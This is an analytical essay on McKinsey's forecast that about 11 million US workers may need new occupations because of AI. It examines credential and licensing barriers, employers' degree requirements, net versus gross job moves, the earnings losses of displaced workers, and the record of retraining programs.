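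McKinsey's summary suggests that few workers lack a direct pathway only because they would lose income. It gives one in seven as the share with a direct pathway, which requires both limited retraining and no loss of income. It gives the same share for workers who can move with little or no retraining, without mentioning pay. If both statements are exact, almost everyone who can move without much retraining can also keep their income. The statements may be two loose descriptions of one figure, but the generally higher pay in growing jobs supports the same conclusion.

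Gonzalez (2026), in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*, concludes instead that the vast majority will need substantial retraining. This is closer to McKinsey's finding but still slightly overstated. Six in seven would need more than "very limited" retraining, and for some of the 41 percent on winding pathways that might mean seven or eight months.

A direct pathway also doesn't guarantee that a worker's pay won't fall. Comparisons like this normally use typical pay in each occupation, and newcomers rarely start at the typical wage. Suppose an experienced assistant earns $52,000, somewhat above the median for the occupation, and moves into one where the median is $50,000 but beginners earn $42,000. The move would pass the pay test because the new occupation has the higher median, but the worker would earn $10,000 less in the first year.

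## What credential requirements do

About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential, according to Ramírez and colleagues. Press accounts divide that figure into 38 percent of growing jobs where the law requires the credential and 47 percent where employers prefer one (Estrada). If these shares apply to the 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations, the law requires a credential for about 6.1 million of them, employers only prefer one for 7.5 million, and neither applies to 2.4 million.

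Catlin and Kutcher write that "nearly half the credential problem" is a hiring convention. They seem to have treated the 47 percent as a share of the jobs that require credentials, but it is a share of all growing jobs. Since 38 and 47 percent add up to 85 percent, convention accounts for about 55 percent (47/85) of the jobs that require credentials. The slip weakens their argument, since the corrected figure means employers could remove more than half of these requirements without any change in the law.

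The 55 percent is a share of jobs, and some jobs have both kinds of requirement. If a state abolished the certificate for home health aides, for example, many employers could keep asking for the longer nursing assistant course they prefer.

### What counts as a requirement

McKinsey's glossary defines a credential as a qualification "associated with entering or performing an occupation." The definition covers both a nursing license, which nurses legally need to practice, and a certificate that some job advertisements mention. "Require" is therefore too strong a word for the 85 percent, because only the 38 percent of jobs with a legal requirement are strictly closed to people without the credential.

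The glossary also sets no threshold for how many employers must ask for a credential before it counts as a requirement. Suppose 40 percent of advertisements for logistics coordinators ask for a degree. An analyst could count 40 percent of those jobs as requiring one, or classify the occupation as a whole and count all or none of them. Across hundreds of occupations, this choice could change the total substantially.

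Catlin and Kutcher include preferences for a particular previous job title in the 47 percent. A previous job title isn't a credential under the glossary's definition. It is a harder obstacle for the workers in this estimate, because a packer who is changing occupations can earn a certificate but won't have already held the new job.

A posting that asks for a degree also doesn't show that everyone in the job has one. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024), in *Skills-Based Hiring*, a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, compared job postings with the education of people already in the work:

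| Occupation | Postings that require a bachelor's degree | Workers who have one |
|---|---|---|
| Web designers | 91% | 71% |
| HR managers | 88% | 72% |
| Industrial designers | 85% | 72% |
| Insurance underwriters | 77% | 61% |
| Logisticians | 76% | 46% |
| Facilities managers | 56% | 39% |

More than half of logisticians have no degree, though employers ask for one in three-quarters of postings. This comparison slightly exaggerates how flexible employers are, because it compares new postings with workers of all ages, some of whom started when fewer employers wanted graduates. Sigelman and colleagues' data on new hires are better evidence. In a large sample of roles that later dropped a degree requirement, at most about 57 percent of the people hired while the requirement was in force had a degree, so employers were already making exceptions for at least four hires in ten.

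### Why states license occupations

Customers often can't judge the quality of a service before buying it, and sometimes not even afterward. A homeowner can't see the wiring behind a wall, and a patient under anesthetic can't compare providers. A license guarantees that somebody has checked the practitioner's training, and the state can revoke it if the practitioner does harm. The case for licensing is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and hard to reverse, as in much of the healthcare work that McKinsey expects to grow.

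But a license also limits competition, so people who already hold one gain from making it harder to get. The R Street Institute's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) argues that licensing may keep people out of jobs without much benefit to the public. R Street is a think tank critical of licensing, but the differences it describes between states are hard to explain by safety alone. Every state licenses cosmetologists, while only a handful license heating and air-conditioning technicians, who could do far more damage. Local rules may cover some of these technicians where the state does not.

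The same review found that the average license requires 362 days of education, one exam and almost $300 in fees. A cashier on median pay who studied full-time for those 362 days would give up nearly $33,000 in wages, far more than the fees. Neely gives six months as the limit for a direct pathway, and the average license takes about twice that long, so a legal requirement alone could keep many moves out of that grade.

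More than half of "middle-skills" jobs, which need some training after high school but not a four-year degree, require a license, compared with 20 to 30 percent of other jobs. A clerk or salesperson without a degree might most reasonably aim for these middle-skills jobs.

### Licenses and moves between occupations

Licensed workers change occupations less often than other workers. In *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, Kleiner and Xu (2025) linked federal household surveys to licensing records and compared licensed workers with similar unlicensed workers. In a summary of an earlier version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that licensed workers were 23.6 percent less likely to switch occupations over the following year and 24.1 percent less likely to have just come from another occupation.

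The second figure partly repeats the first, so it is less direct evidence that licenses keep people out than it appears to be. In an occupation of constant size, the number of people who enter equals the number who leave. If nurses rarely leave nursing, hospitals will have few vacancies and few of their nurses will be new, even if the license is easy to get. Nurses may also stay because they like the work or because they spent years training for it.

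The surveys may exaggerate the difference. The gap of 23.6 percent equals 9.7 percentage points, which implies that roughly 41 percent of the comparison group changed occupations in a single year, an implausibly high share. Some of those people probably kept the same job but described it differently, such as "office manager" one year and "administrator" the next. A licensed electrician is likely to answer "electrician" both times, which would make the gap in mobility look larger than it is.

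Even if the estimates are taken at face value, licensing has a modest effect on occupational mobility. Kleiner and Xu calculate that it explains at least 7.7 percent of the decline in mobility over about two decades, so other causes could be much larger. They also found that licenses are less of a barrier for people without a job than for people with one, probably because someone out of work gives up less pay to train. A clerk may therefore find it easier to qualify for a licensed occupation after a layoff than before it, if savings or benefits last through the training.

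Wages grew 5.4 percentage points more for workers who switched into a licensed occupation than for those who switched into an unlicensed one, a difference of about $1,834 for the average worker. This premium may exist partly because licensing limits the number of competitors. It would probably shrink if several million transitioning workers entered licensed occupations, or if states removed the licensing requirements to let them in.

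### Licenses and moves between states

States issue most licenses, and a worker who moves to another state may have to qualify again. Johnson and Kleiner (2018), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, studied 22 licensed occupations using census data on where people had moved, and found that differences between states' requirements reduced migration by 36 percent relative to workers in other occupations. Several later studies of particular professions found little or no effect, so 36 percent is at the high end of the estimates.

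Recent reforms offer a better test because states adopted them at different times. Under universal recognition, a state accepts a license from any other state without making the holder repeat the whole process. By 2025, 28 states had adopted some form of it, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), though some accept only licenses with requirements "substantially equivalent" to their own.

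Kihwan Bae and Edward Timmons studied 18 states that adopted universal recognition of out-of-state licenses between 2013 and 2021. They compared workers in 21 licensed occupations with unlicensed workers, before and after the reform, in a sample that included 860,752 licensed people. In their brief for the Cato Institute, they report that employment among licensed workers rose by 0.98 percentage points. They also report that migration into the reforming states among people whose licenses had been hardest to transfer rose from about 1.6 to 2.4 percent, an increase of 0.77 percentage points, or 48.4 percent.

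In a Princeton thesis covering 24 states, Jain (2026) found a similarly small gain in employment but no significant effect on migration. The migration results may not conflict, since a rise among holders of the least portable licenses could be too small to detect in an average over all licensed workers. The wage results do conflict, because wages fell after the reform in Bae and Timmons's data but rose by 3.3 percent in Jain's.

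Recognizing out-of-state licenses can also help customers even when workers don't move. Oh and Kleiner (2025), in *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, found that the share of working-age people with a personal doctor or other provider rose by 6 percentage points after states adopted universal recognition. Doctors did not move between states in greater numbers, according to NBER's *Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition and Healthcare Access* (2025), but more of them treated patients across state lines, some by video. States that recognized licenses only for residents saw no significant gain.

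*License on the Way* (2026), Bae's study of military spouses, found the largest effect on employment. Between 2011 and 2019, 45 states introduced faster licensing for spouses who arrive from elsewhere. Employment among those who had recently moved rose by 7.8 percentage points, or about 17 percent, according to Bae's brief for the Archbridge Institute. The comparison is unusually reliable because the military decides where these families live, so the spouses didn't choose states with plenty of work.

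These reforms help people who already have a license. A nurse who moves from Ohio to Arizona benefits from them, but a cashier in Ohio who wants to become a nurse still needs the same degree and has to pass the same exam. McKinsey's 11 million are mostly in the cashier's position. Catlin and Kutcher recommend that states cut back their licensing requirements, which could help cashiers too, but the studies of license recognition don't test that. A closer test would compare the same occupation in a state that abolished its license and a state that kept it, and measure complaints and injuries as well as how many people enter the occupation.

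States have limited room to cut credential requirements. Nurse practitioners are the fastest-growing occupation in the official projections, and no serious reformer proposes letting people prescribe drugs without training. States could more safely cut requirements that are stricter than their neighbors', or drop licenses that most other states don't require.

### Why employers ask for degrees

Sigelman and colleagues write that employers have long treated a degree as a sign of persistence, basic skills and general ability. Requiring a degree also became easier as the share of Americans who had graduated from college rose from 8 percent in 1960 to 38 percent in 2022. Many employers added degree requirements to jobs whose tasks had not changed.

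Requiring a degree can make sense for each employer even when it excludes many good workers. Suppose 200 people apply for one job in logistics. Half have degrees, and 60 of those 100 graduates could do the job well, as could 40 of the other 100. If the employer interviews only graduates, the chance that an interviewee is capable rises from 50 to 60 percent at no cost, but the 40 capable applicants without degrees don't get interviews. A practical test at $200 per applicant would identify all 100 capable people, but it would cost $40,000, and the employer needs only one of them.

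Software makes the shortcut even easier. Many companies use recruiting programs that automatically check résumés for a degree, as McKinsey noted in its earlier work on low-wage workers, so a person may never read an application without one. Hiring managers also have a personal reason to be cautious, since colleagues are more likely to question a failed hire if the person lacked the usual background.

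A degree can also certify skills that the job needs. Some of what a business student learns about forecasting or budgets, for example, is useful to a project manager. An employer that drops the degree requirement for such a job still needs those skills and has to find them another way or teach them.

### What happened when employers stopped asking

Sigelman and colleagues tracked 769,980 roles at large firms, counting each occupation at each employer as one role. Between 2014 and 2023, a period of publicity about hiring for skills, about 27,000 of these roles dropped a degree requirement. That is 3.5 percent of all the roles and around 8 percent of those that required a bachelor's degree at the start.

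For 11,332 of these roles, the researchers could match the advertisements to the career histories of people the firms hired before and after the change. They compared each role with similar ones at similar firms. The share of new hires without a degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points, from perhaps 44 in every 100 to 47 or 48.

Sigelman and colleagues estimate that, across the whole economy, dropping degree requirements led to about 97,000 additional hires of people without degrees in 2023, out of 77 million hires. They extrapolated this from large firms, but even ten times as many would be about 1.3 percent of all hires.

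Firms varied widely around the average. Thirty-seven percent of them, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, increased their hiring of people without degrees in these roles by about 18 percent. Another 45 percent, including Bank of America and Oracle, changed their job advertisements but not their hiring. The remaining 18 percent, including Nike and Delta Air Lines, hired more people without degrees at first and then went back to their old pattern.

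An average firm that copied the leaders would probably achieve less than their 18 percent. Sigelman and colleagues sorted firms by their hiring results, so the top group includes some whose mix of applicants happened to change in the right direction. The firms that changed only their advertisements also started with somewhat more hires without degrees, so some of them may have dropped a rule that their managers had stopped following years before.

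*The Skillability Index* (Woodyard, Saleh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Burning Glass Institute, supports the idea that job advertisements are a poor guide to hiring. It identifies a group of "Quiet Reformers," employers that hire many people without degrees while still advertising for graduates. It also describes employers that hire such workers readily but seldom promote them. A worker can therefore be hired without a degree but still face the requirement when seeking promotion.

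Employers and workers both seem to gain when these hires work out. At the leading firms, 58 percent of hires without degrees stayed for at least two years, compared with 48 percent of graduates. Workers without degrees who moved into these roles earned about 25 percent more than before, a gain of about $12,400 a year. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that pay from salary websites and job advertisements and did not observe what each person earned.

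The difference in retention may also depend on other employers keeping their degree requirements. If most firms still screen out people without degrees, those workers have fewer places to go and more reason to stay. If every firm dropped the requirement, some of the difference in retention would probably disappear, which would weaken the business case for dropping it.

### Shorter and stackable credentials

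Catlin and Kutcher also want states to make credentials "modular and stackable," so that short qualifications add up to longer ones. Third Way, a center-left think tank, gives the example of a medical assistant, a job that often takes a year of training and paid an average of $16.15 an hour. With further training between periods of work, the assistant could become a registered nurse at $35.36 an hour, and eventually a physician assistant at $50.37.

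Training in stages would help people who can't afford several years without wages, because each stage leads to a paid job. But the next college has to accept credits from the earlier stage. If a nursing program gives no credit for the first year, the medical assistant has a job but is no closer to a nursing license. The first job also pays poorly, and a bookkeeper earning $50,670 a year would take a large pay cut to become a medical assistant.

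CBS News' *Looking for a pay bump?* reports 2026 Census Bureau research that found median earnings were 16 percent higher for workers with a short credential (a certificate, certification or license) than for workers at the same level without one. The comparison can't show how much of the difference the credential caused, because ambitious workers and workers with supportive employers are more likely to get one.

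In *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training*, Strohl (2026) doubts that nondegree credentials do much on their own. Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce found that about 74 percent of prime-age workers with a certification or license also have a college degree, while only 13 percent stopped at a high school diploma.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 74 percent includes doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose licenses normally require a degree. Without people who have graduate degrees, the share is lower but still about 62 percent. The Census analysis also found higher average earnings among people without degrees who held a short credential, a comparison more relevant to a cashier. Strohl points out that researchers also need to know which credential came first. A graduate who adds a certificate in data analysis uses it very differently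 from a packer who has no other credential.

### What dropping preferences could open

McKinsey's time test already leaves out employer preferences, so removing all of them might not change its pathway grades. Doing so would make more of the existing pathways usable, but workers would still have to learn just as many skills.

The table below gives rough numbers, assuming that 47 percent of workers in each grade are heading for a job where an employer's preference is the only credential barrier.

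| Grade of pathway | Workers | Facing only an employer's preference | What remains if employers drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.5 million | 0.7 million | Little or no retraining |
| Winding | 4.5 million | 2.1 million | New skills to learn, or a pay cut |
| Unpaved | 5.0 million | 2.3 million | Large skill gaps or lower pay |

On these assumptions, employers' preference for a degree or certificate is an obstacle for about 5.2 million workers. If employers dropped it, only about 700,000 of them, or 6 percent of the 11 million, could change occupations with little retraining. The true number is probably lower, because some of these workers already have the degree or certificate and employers already make exceptions for others.

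Employers' behavior suggests a similar limit. If they dropped credential preferences for all 7.5 million of the affected growing jobs and changed their hiring as much as the average firm that Sigelman and colleagues studied, about 260,000 more of those jobs would go to people without degrees. If every employer matched the leading firms, and the 18 percent change reported for those firms is in percentage points, the number would be about 1.4 million. Both figures count each new job once and treat every credential preference as a preference for a degree. Many of the people hired would be young workers or people moving by choice, who are not part of the 11 million.

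Sigelman and colleagues suggest that employers could open at least 250,000 jobs a year by dropping degree requirements in occupations where many workers have no degree. Construction managers are the best example, with about 63,000 openings in an occupational group that McKinsey expects to grow. But web developers, computer programmers, payroll clerks and planning clerks make up nearly two-fifths of the total. The list dates from February 2024, and AI has since become much better at coding and clerical work, so some of these occupations may have fewer openings.

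Skills-based hiring mainly helps people who already have the skills but lack a credential to prove it. A packer who has never done mechanical assembly would still be rejected after a practical test, though for a more relevant reason. Ruth, the administrative assistant, has some of the skills a project manager needs. Without the degree requirement, an employer might at least interview her for that job, but she would still have to learn to forecast costs.

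Ruth's best chance may be with her current employer. Catlin and Kutcher describe companies that lay off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another. An employer can learn something about a stranger from a degree, but a manager who has worked with Ruth for years already knows whether she is reliable and quick to learn. The company could move her into a junior post and teach her the rest while paying her, so she would also avoid the months without income. But Woodyard and colleagues found that some employers willing to hire people without degrees still pass them over for promotion.

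## What records of real job changes show

Ramírez and colleagues write that the coming decade may require "the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history." They estimate that 770,000 workers a year would leave their occupational group. Gioino reports that this is 3.6 times the historical average, which implies an average of about 214,000 a year. From 2019 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic, 788,000 workers a year left their occupational group.

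The average of 214,000 a year must measure something narrower than all changes of occupation. It equals only about one employee in 730, and Americans change occupations far more often than that.

### Gross and net moves

Suppose a town has only offices and hospitals. In one year, 100 office workers take hospital jobs and 80 hospital workers take office jobs. There are 180 gross moves, which is everyone who changed, and 20 net moves, which is the difference between the two groups. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers, 2023) calls the other 160 moves "excess" because they cancel out. In the paper's survey data on Americans who lost or left a job and later found another, net moves are about a tenth of gross moves in almost every occupational group.

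The number of office jobs can fall without any office worker taking a hospital job. If 20 office workers retire and aren't replaced, and hospitals hire 20 nursing graduates, the town ends up with the same mix of jobs as if the office workers had become nurses.

| | A year with many moves | A year with none |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers who take hospital jobs | 100 | 0 |
| Hospital workers who take office jobs | 80 | 0 |
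| Office workers who retire without a replacement | 0 | 20 |
| Graduates who start work in hospitals | 0 | 20 |
| Gross moves | 180 | 0 |
| Change in office jobs | −20 | −20 |

An analyst who knows only the number of jobs in each group will get the same answer for both years, even though 180 people changed careers in one year and nobody did in the other.

### Which one McKinsey counts

The 11 million appears to be a net count, and the 770,000 almost certainly is too. Ellingrud and colleagues based their 2023 count of past shifts on "net increases and decreases in employment" and said it was impossible to trace individual moves.

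The size of the numbers supports this reading. In *What's behind occupational separations?* (2019), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that 6.4 percent of workers would switch occupations each year between 2016 and 2026. Its model estimates a worker's chance of moving to a different occupational group, so the rate is fairly comparable to McKinsey's figure. At that rate, about 157 million employees would make some 10 million moves a year, which is 13 times McKinsey's yearly forecast and 47 times the historical yearly average that the forecast implies.

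Net figures are much closer to McKinsey's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the office and sales groups together will lose about 1.06 million jobs from 2024 to 2034, or 106,000 a year. Given that scale, a historical average of 214,000 a year is plausible.

Catlin and Kutcher therefore go too far when they write that 770,000 workers a year "will need to cross occupational lines." Many more people than that will change occupations anyway, mostly for reasons unrelated to automation. Fewer than 770,000 a year may change because demand for their work fell, since retirements will absorb some of the losses.

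Catlin and Kutcher also write that "many" of the 11 million will stay within their occupational group, while Gioino writes that most will have to leave it. Both descriptions are consistent with about seven in ten leaving and three in ten staying.

Past job changes, however, followed a different pattern. From 2019 to 2022, workers made 788,000 shifts between occupational groups a year, or about 2.4 million in total. Ellingrud and colleagues counted 8.6 million shifts between occupations over the same three years, so only a little over a quarter crossed group lines. McKinsey may expect whole groups to shrink in a way they didn't during the pandemic. Shifts were also probably counted differently in the two reports, since the occupational groups were redrawn.

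### How exceptional the decade would be

Part of the increase over the historical average would happen without AI, because total employment is growing more slowly. US employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of only 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. Suppose office employment grows six percentage points less than total employment in each decade. In the earlier decade, it would have grown by 4.9 percent, and a net count would have recorded no shifts out of office work. In the coming decade, it would shrink by 2.5 percent, and the same method would count about 470,000 shifts, even though the mix of jobs was changing just as gradually as before.

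Retirements may also distort the comparison. If the 2026 report subtracted retirements only from past shifts, as the 2023 report seems to have done, the 770,000 figure includes jobs that retirees will vacate, while the historical average excludes them. If retirees accounted for a third of the 770,000, the comparable figure would be about 513,000, or 2.4 times the average.

By McKinsey's own earlier figures, workers changed occupations at a higher rate just before the pandemic than they would under its new forecast. Ellingrud and colleagues wrote that the 8.6 million occupational shifts from 2019 to 2022 were 50 percent more than in the previous three years, which implies about 5.7 million in that earlier period, or 1.9 million a year. The new forecast of 11 million over ten years averages 1.1 million a year.

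That is probably an artifact of the shorter periods. An occupation that loses 100,000 jobs in one three-year period and regains them in the next adds 100,000 shifts to a three-year count but none to a count over the whole decade. A fair test would apply one method to every ten-year period since, say, 1980.

Florida, the urbanist Gioino interviewed, points out that most people once worked in agriculture and that about 1 percent do now. According to the Department of Agriculture, farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 4 percent in 1970, a fall of roughly half a percentage point a year for 70 years. McKinsey's 770,000 a year is also about half a percent of employees, but for only one decade. Measured by the share of people who change their field of work, the forecast would therefore match the pace of the move out of farming for that decade. McKinsey's claim to a historical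 record is still defensible if it includes the 70 percent of workers whose tasks would change, many of whom would never leave their occupation.

### What surveys of workers find

Household surveys record the gross moves that McKinsey's count leaves out, but their results differ widely. *Occupational and Industrial Mobility in the United States 1969–93* uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same families year after year. It estimates that 15 to 20 percent of men changed occupation each year in the 1970s, and 20 to 25 percent from 1981 to 1993. The later range is about three to four times the Bureau's 6.4 percent.

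Much of the gap could come from the inconsistent job descriptions that also make research on licensing less reliable. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers estimated the size of this error using a federal survey that, between 1985 and 1986, stopped asking people to describe their job from scratch each time. They found that someone who returned to the same occupational group after unemployment had about a 20 percent chance of being recorded as having changed it. If other surveys have similar error rates, a large part of the mobility they report did not happen.

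Errors of this kind matter less for comparisons over time, as long as the survey keeps its method. In *What Goes Up May Come Down*, Ruder and Sánchez (2026) sorted occupations by quality and measured how many workers moved up or down each year. Between 2018 and 2024, 6.6 percent of workers in the lowest-quality occupations moved to better ones in a year, and 8.0 percent of those in middle-quality occupations moved to worse ones. The rates became more variable, but they were only slightly different in 2024 from what they had been in 2018.

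The pandemic therefore seems to have left no lasting increase in upward mobility, and AI had not visibly changed the yearly rates by 2024. The data end too early to show the effect of the more capable AI agents that followed.

Half of workers would move up at least once within a decade if each had a 6.6 percent chance every year, but the chances are uneven. Ruder and Sánchez found that younger and better-educated workers were more likely to rise and less likely to fall. In the Bureau's model, the chance of switching occupations in a year falls from 5.7 percent at age 18 or 19 to 1.4 percent in the late fifties for a woman with a bachelor's degree who works full time as a healthcare professional. Among women in their late fifties who do office work, the chance is 3.2 percent for those with only a high school diploma and 5.2 percent for those with a bachelor's degree. The workers McKinsey expects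 to need new occupations are not the ones who already switch most often.

McKinsey's model also depends on workers leaving shrinking occupations for growing ones. In *Trapped in Declining Occupations*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) used government projections of which occupations would grow to study moves between occupations from 2000 to 2020. They found that workers in declining occupations often moved into other declining occupations, and nearly 60 percent of them moved down. Those who reached a growing occupation fared better, with almost half entering better-paid work. But moves from declining to growing occupations made up only 5 percent of all changes of occupation.

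If 5 percent of 10 million yearly moves went from shrinking to growing occupations, that would be about 500,000 people a year, less than half of McKinsey's 1.1 million. The comparison is rough, since a finer list of occupations would show more moves in total. The 5 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how many moves began in a shrinking occupation. If a fifth of them did, and a quarter of all moves ended in a growing one, the share would be 5 percent even if workers chose their new occupations at random. The share may be low partly because few people were in shrinking occupations at the time.

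### Why the pandemic years are a poor precedent

Gioino reports McKinsey's observation that workers made 788,000 moves a year between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. This is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because a count of jobs does not track what happened to the people who left them. Ellingrud and colleagues acknowledged they could not tell how many of the better-paid jobs went to people who had moved up and how many to newcomers. They also noted that, as of April 2023, lower labor force participation still left about 1.9 million fewer people working or looking for work than before the pandemic.

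The people who changed jobs did so under unusually good conditions. About 48 million Americans left their jobs in 2021 and 51 million in 2022, and employers still had some ten million vacancies in April 2023. Restaurants and shops lost staff largely because other employers offered something better. Companies that couldn't find experienced applicants hired people without the usual background and trained them. Ellingrud and colleagues warned that this might not continue.

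It matters a great deal to workers whether they find a new job before or after losing the old one. A waiter who left for a warehouse in 2021 usually had the new job lined up before quitting, and could turn down a bad offer. A secretary whose employer closes the typing pool has no job to fall back on and may be competing with many other local secretaries. Catlin and Kutcher add that the pandemic surge lasted a year or two, while they expect the new one to last at least ten.

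Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers studied how occupation changes vary over the business cycle, mainly using data on Americans who became unemployed and found work again between 1983 and 2014. When jobs are plentiful, more of the unemployed change occupation, but most of those moves cancel out. In recessions, when jobs are hardest to find, fewer people change, yet the net movement from some occupations to others grows. Unemployment also lasts longer in a recession, and the increase is about 35 percent larger for people who change occupation than for those who return to their old one.

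Many unemployed people wait for their old kind of work to return. Overall, 44 percent of those who found a job changed occupational group. The share was only ten points higher among those who had been out of work for at least nine months. Even after a year, about 45 percent of those who found work returned to their previous occupation. In the model Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers built to explain this, waiting can be sensible because changing occupation is costly and a person's prospects in the old one may improve.

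Waiting for the old work to return often makes sense for a construction worker in a slump, since people will want houses again. It makes much less sense for a data entry clerk whose work a machine now does. But when employers stop advertising for clerks, the clerk can't easily tell whether the occupation is having a bad year or ending, and may use up savings that could have paid for a course while waiting for jobs that never come back.

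### What a forced change costs

Economists have measured the cost of losing a job more thoroughly than the cost of changing occupation. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, used Pennsylvania earnings records to follow workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and left while it was cutting its workforce sharply. It compared their earnings before and after the job loss with those of similar workers who kept their jobs, so that lasting differences between the two groups would not distort the result.

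The workers' earnings began to slip before they left, fell steeply when they did and then only partly recovered. Five or six years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. For an administrative assistant on median pay, that would be a loss of nearly $12,000 a year. A 25 percent loss is probably near the upper end for McKinsey's 11 million. The Pennsylvania workers had long careers with one firm, so they had more seniority to lose than a cashier with two years at a supermarket, and many lost their jobs in the deep recession of the early 1980s.

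Christopher Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) groups displaced workers by the kind of job they found next. Earnings losses fell mainly on those who moved to a lower-paying occupation. More people had to make that move in recessions, and each of them lost more. This suggests that changing occupation accounts for much of the loss. But people who return to their old occupation may be stronger candidates who might have lost less in any occupation, so the gap between the two groups probably overstates the effect of changing occupation itself.

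Forsythe (2018), in *Occupational Job Ladders and the Efficient Reallocation of Displaced Workers*, compared people who made equally large changes of occupation. Displaced workers moved up and down the occupational ladder at about the same rates as other workers, so losing a job didn't generally push people into the wrong kind of work. But they earned 9 percent less per hour than people who had made a similar move without losing a job. If a clerk who moved by choice earned $25 an hour in a new occupation, a displaced clerk who made the same move would earn $22.75, or about $4,700 less a year for full-time work.

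McKinsey's pay test does not adjust for this difference, so a displaced worker could take a route with no expected loss of income and still earn less than the going rate.

According to Carrillo-Tudela, Visschers and Wiczer, well-paid workers who have to change occupation in a recession can suffer large losses over a lifetime, while low-paid workers lose mainly the raises they would have earned by moving up to better jobs. Most of McKinsey's 11 million are low-paid, so comparing their pay just before and after the change could miss most of the loss. A retail salesperson who earns $16 an hour both before and after appears to have lost nothing, but might have reached $22 without the recession.

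A worker can avoid many of these losses by changing occupation inside the same company, as Ruth might at her law firm. Forsythe (2023), in *Occupational Job Ladders within and between Firms*, found that most changes of occupation happen this way. The option is less useful to people who have to leave their whole occupational group. A supermarket can make a cashier a stock manager, but it doesn't employ home health aides.

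### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, working as a telephone operator, connecting calls by hand, was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network, which let callers dial numbers themselves. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to the operators. Because AT&T converted cities at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare women in cities that had the switches with women in cities that did not yet have them. This helps separate the effect of the switches from that of the Depression, which affected both groups.

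Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who entered the labor market afterward were no less likely to have work. Growth in other jobs, including secretarial and restaurant work, made up for the loss, so a count of jobs would have shown little harm.

Feigenbaum and Gross then linked census records to find the women who were operators when the switches were installed. Ten years later, these women were more likely than operators in other cities to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work. The new opportunities went largely to people who had not yet started a career, rather than to these operators.

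The case supports McKinsey's view that new jobs can replace those lost to a machine, and also its concern about who gets them. It differs from McKinsey's forecast in that a single technology eliminated one occupation while nearby offices were hiring more women every year. McKinsey expects office work, retail and logistics to shrink at the same time, so workers who lose jobs in one of these fields would find fewer openings in the others. Secretarial work, which employed many of the young women who might once have become operators, is among the occupations it expects to shrink.

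### Who is able to adapt

Workers who are equally exposed to AI can differ in their chances of recovering from a job loss. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre tried to measure those chances in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), a version of which Brookings published. They scored 356 occupations, covering about 96 percent of the workforce, on workers' savings, their age, the density of the local labor market and how well their skills transfer to other jobs. Savings give workers time to search, younger workers have longer to benefit from retraining, and workers in a large city have more employers within reach.

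Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better placed than the median to cope with a job loss, which is more encouraging than the exposure figures alone would suggest. Many of them are well-paid professionals with savings. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, have high exposure and a low capacity to adapt. Clerical and administrative workers make up much of this group.

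The 6.1 million and McKinsey's 11 million both include office workers, but they measure different things. Manning and Aguirre counted people who would struggle if they lost their jobs and did not forecast whether they would lose them. Their measure of exposure covers AI and largely leaves out robots, so it would miss many of the packers and dishwashers on McKinsey's list. Those workers tend to have little savings, so including them would probably raise the 6.1 million.

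This kind of index only ranks occupations against one another. Workers in an occupation that scores above the median are better placed than most, but most workers might still find a job loss very hard. The index also averages over everyone in an occupation, so it gives the same score to a 28-year-old administrative assistant whose spouse earns well and a 59-year-old one who is caring for a parent.

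In *Pivots Without Pathways*, Fuller, McKittrick and colleagues (2026) asked low-wage workers and community college students how they move into new work. The Harvard team spent two years on a nationally representative survey, along with interviews and focus groups that also included career coaches. Nearly half of the moves people described were sideways or a reaction to events, such as a layoff or a change in family life. Few people had followed a planned sequence of jobs like those on a pathway map.

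Most participants could find plenty of career information online but did not trust it. They had seen misleading job postings and dealt with automated hiring systems, and they struggled to use general advice to decide what to do next. A map showing that cashiers share many skills with pharmacy technicians would be of limited help to a cashier who doesn't know whether local pharmacies would hire a cashier.

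People relied most on family and friends. In low-wage work, such contacts often lead to more of the same work, because a cashier's friends probably know about jobs in shops. Fuller and colleagues found that acquaintances in other industries and income groups were rarer but especially valuable, since a recommendation from inside a company often decides who advances. This may help explain why so many people leave one declining occupation for another, since they go where somebody can vouch for them and those contacts often work in similar jobs.

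Low pay also makes it harder to look for a better job. Workers whose wages did not cover basic needs put immediate income ahead of long-term prospects, and irregular schedules and long commutes left them little time to search or study. Career coaches could help, but heavy caseloads limited the support they could give each client, and many spent part of their time helping clients find housing, childcare or health coverage before they could discuss careers.

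## What trials of retraining have found

Of the workers McKinsey estimates may need new occupations, about 86 percent have only a "winding" or "unpaved" pathway, and most of those would have to retrain to reach a growing job. Governments and charities have offered retraining to displaced and low-wage workers for decades. In careful tests, some of these programs produced no measurable gain in pay, while others raised it by up to a third.

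### Why random assignment matters

Suppose 1,000 laid-off clerks visit a job center and 200 of them take a course. A year later, the 200 earn $3,000 more on average than the other 800. The course may have raised their pay, but people who sign up for months of study may also be more determined, or have a spouse whose salary covers the rent, and they might have found better jobs anyway.

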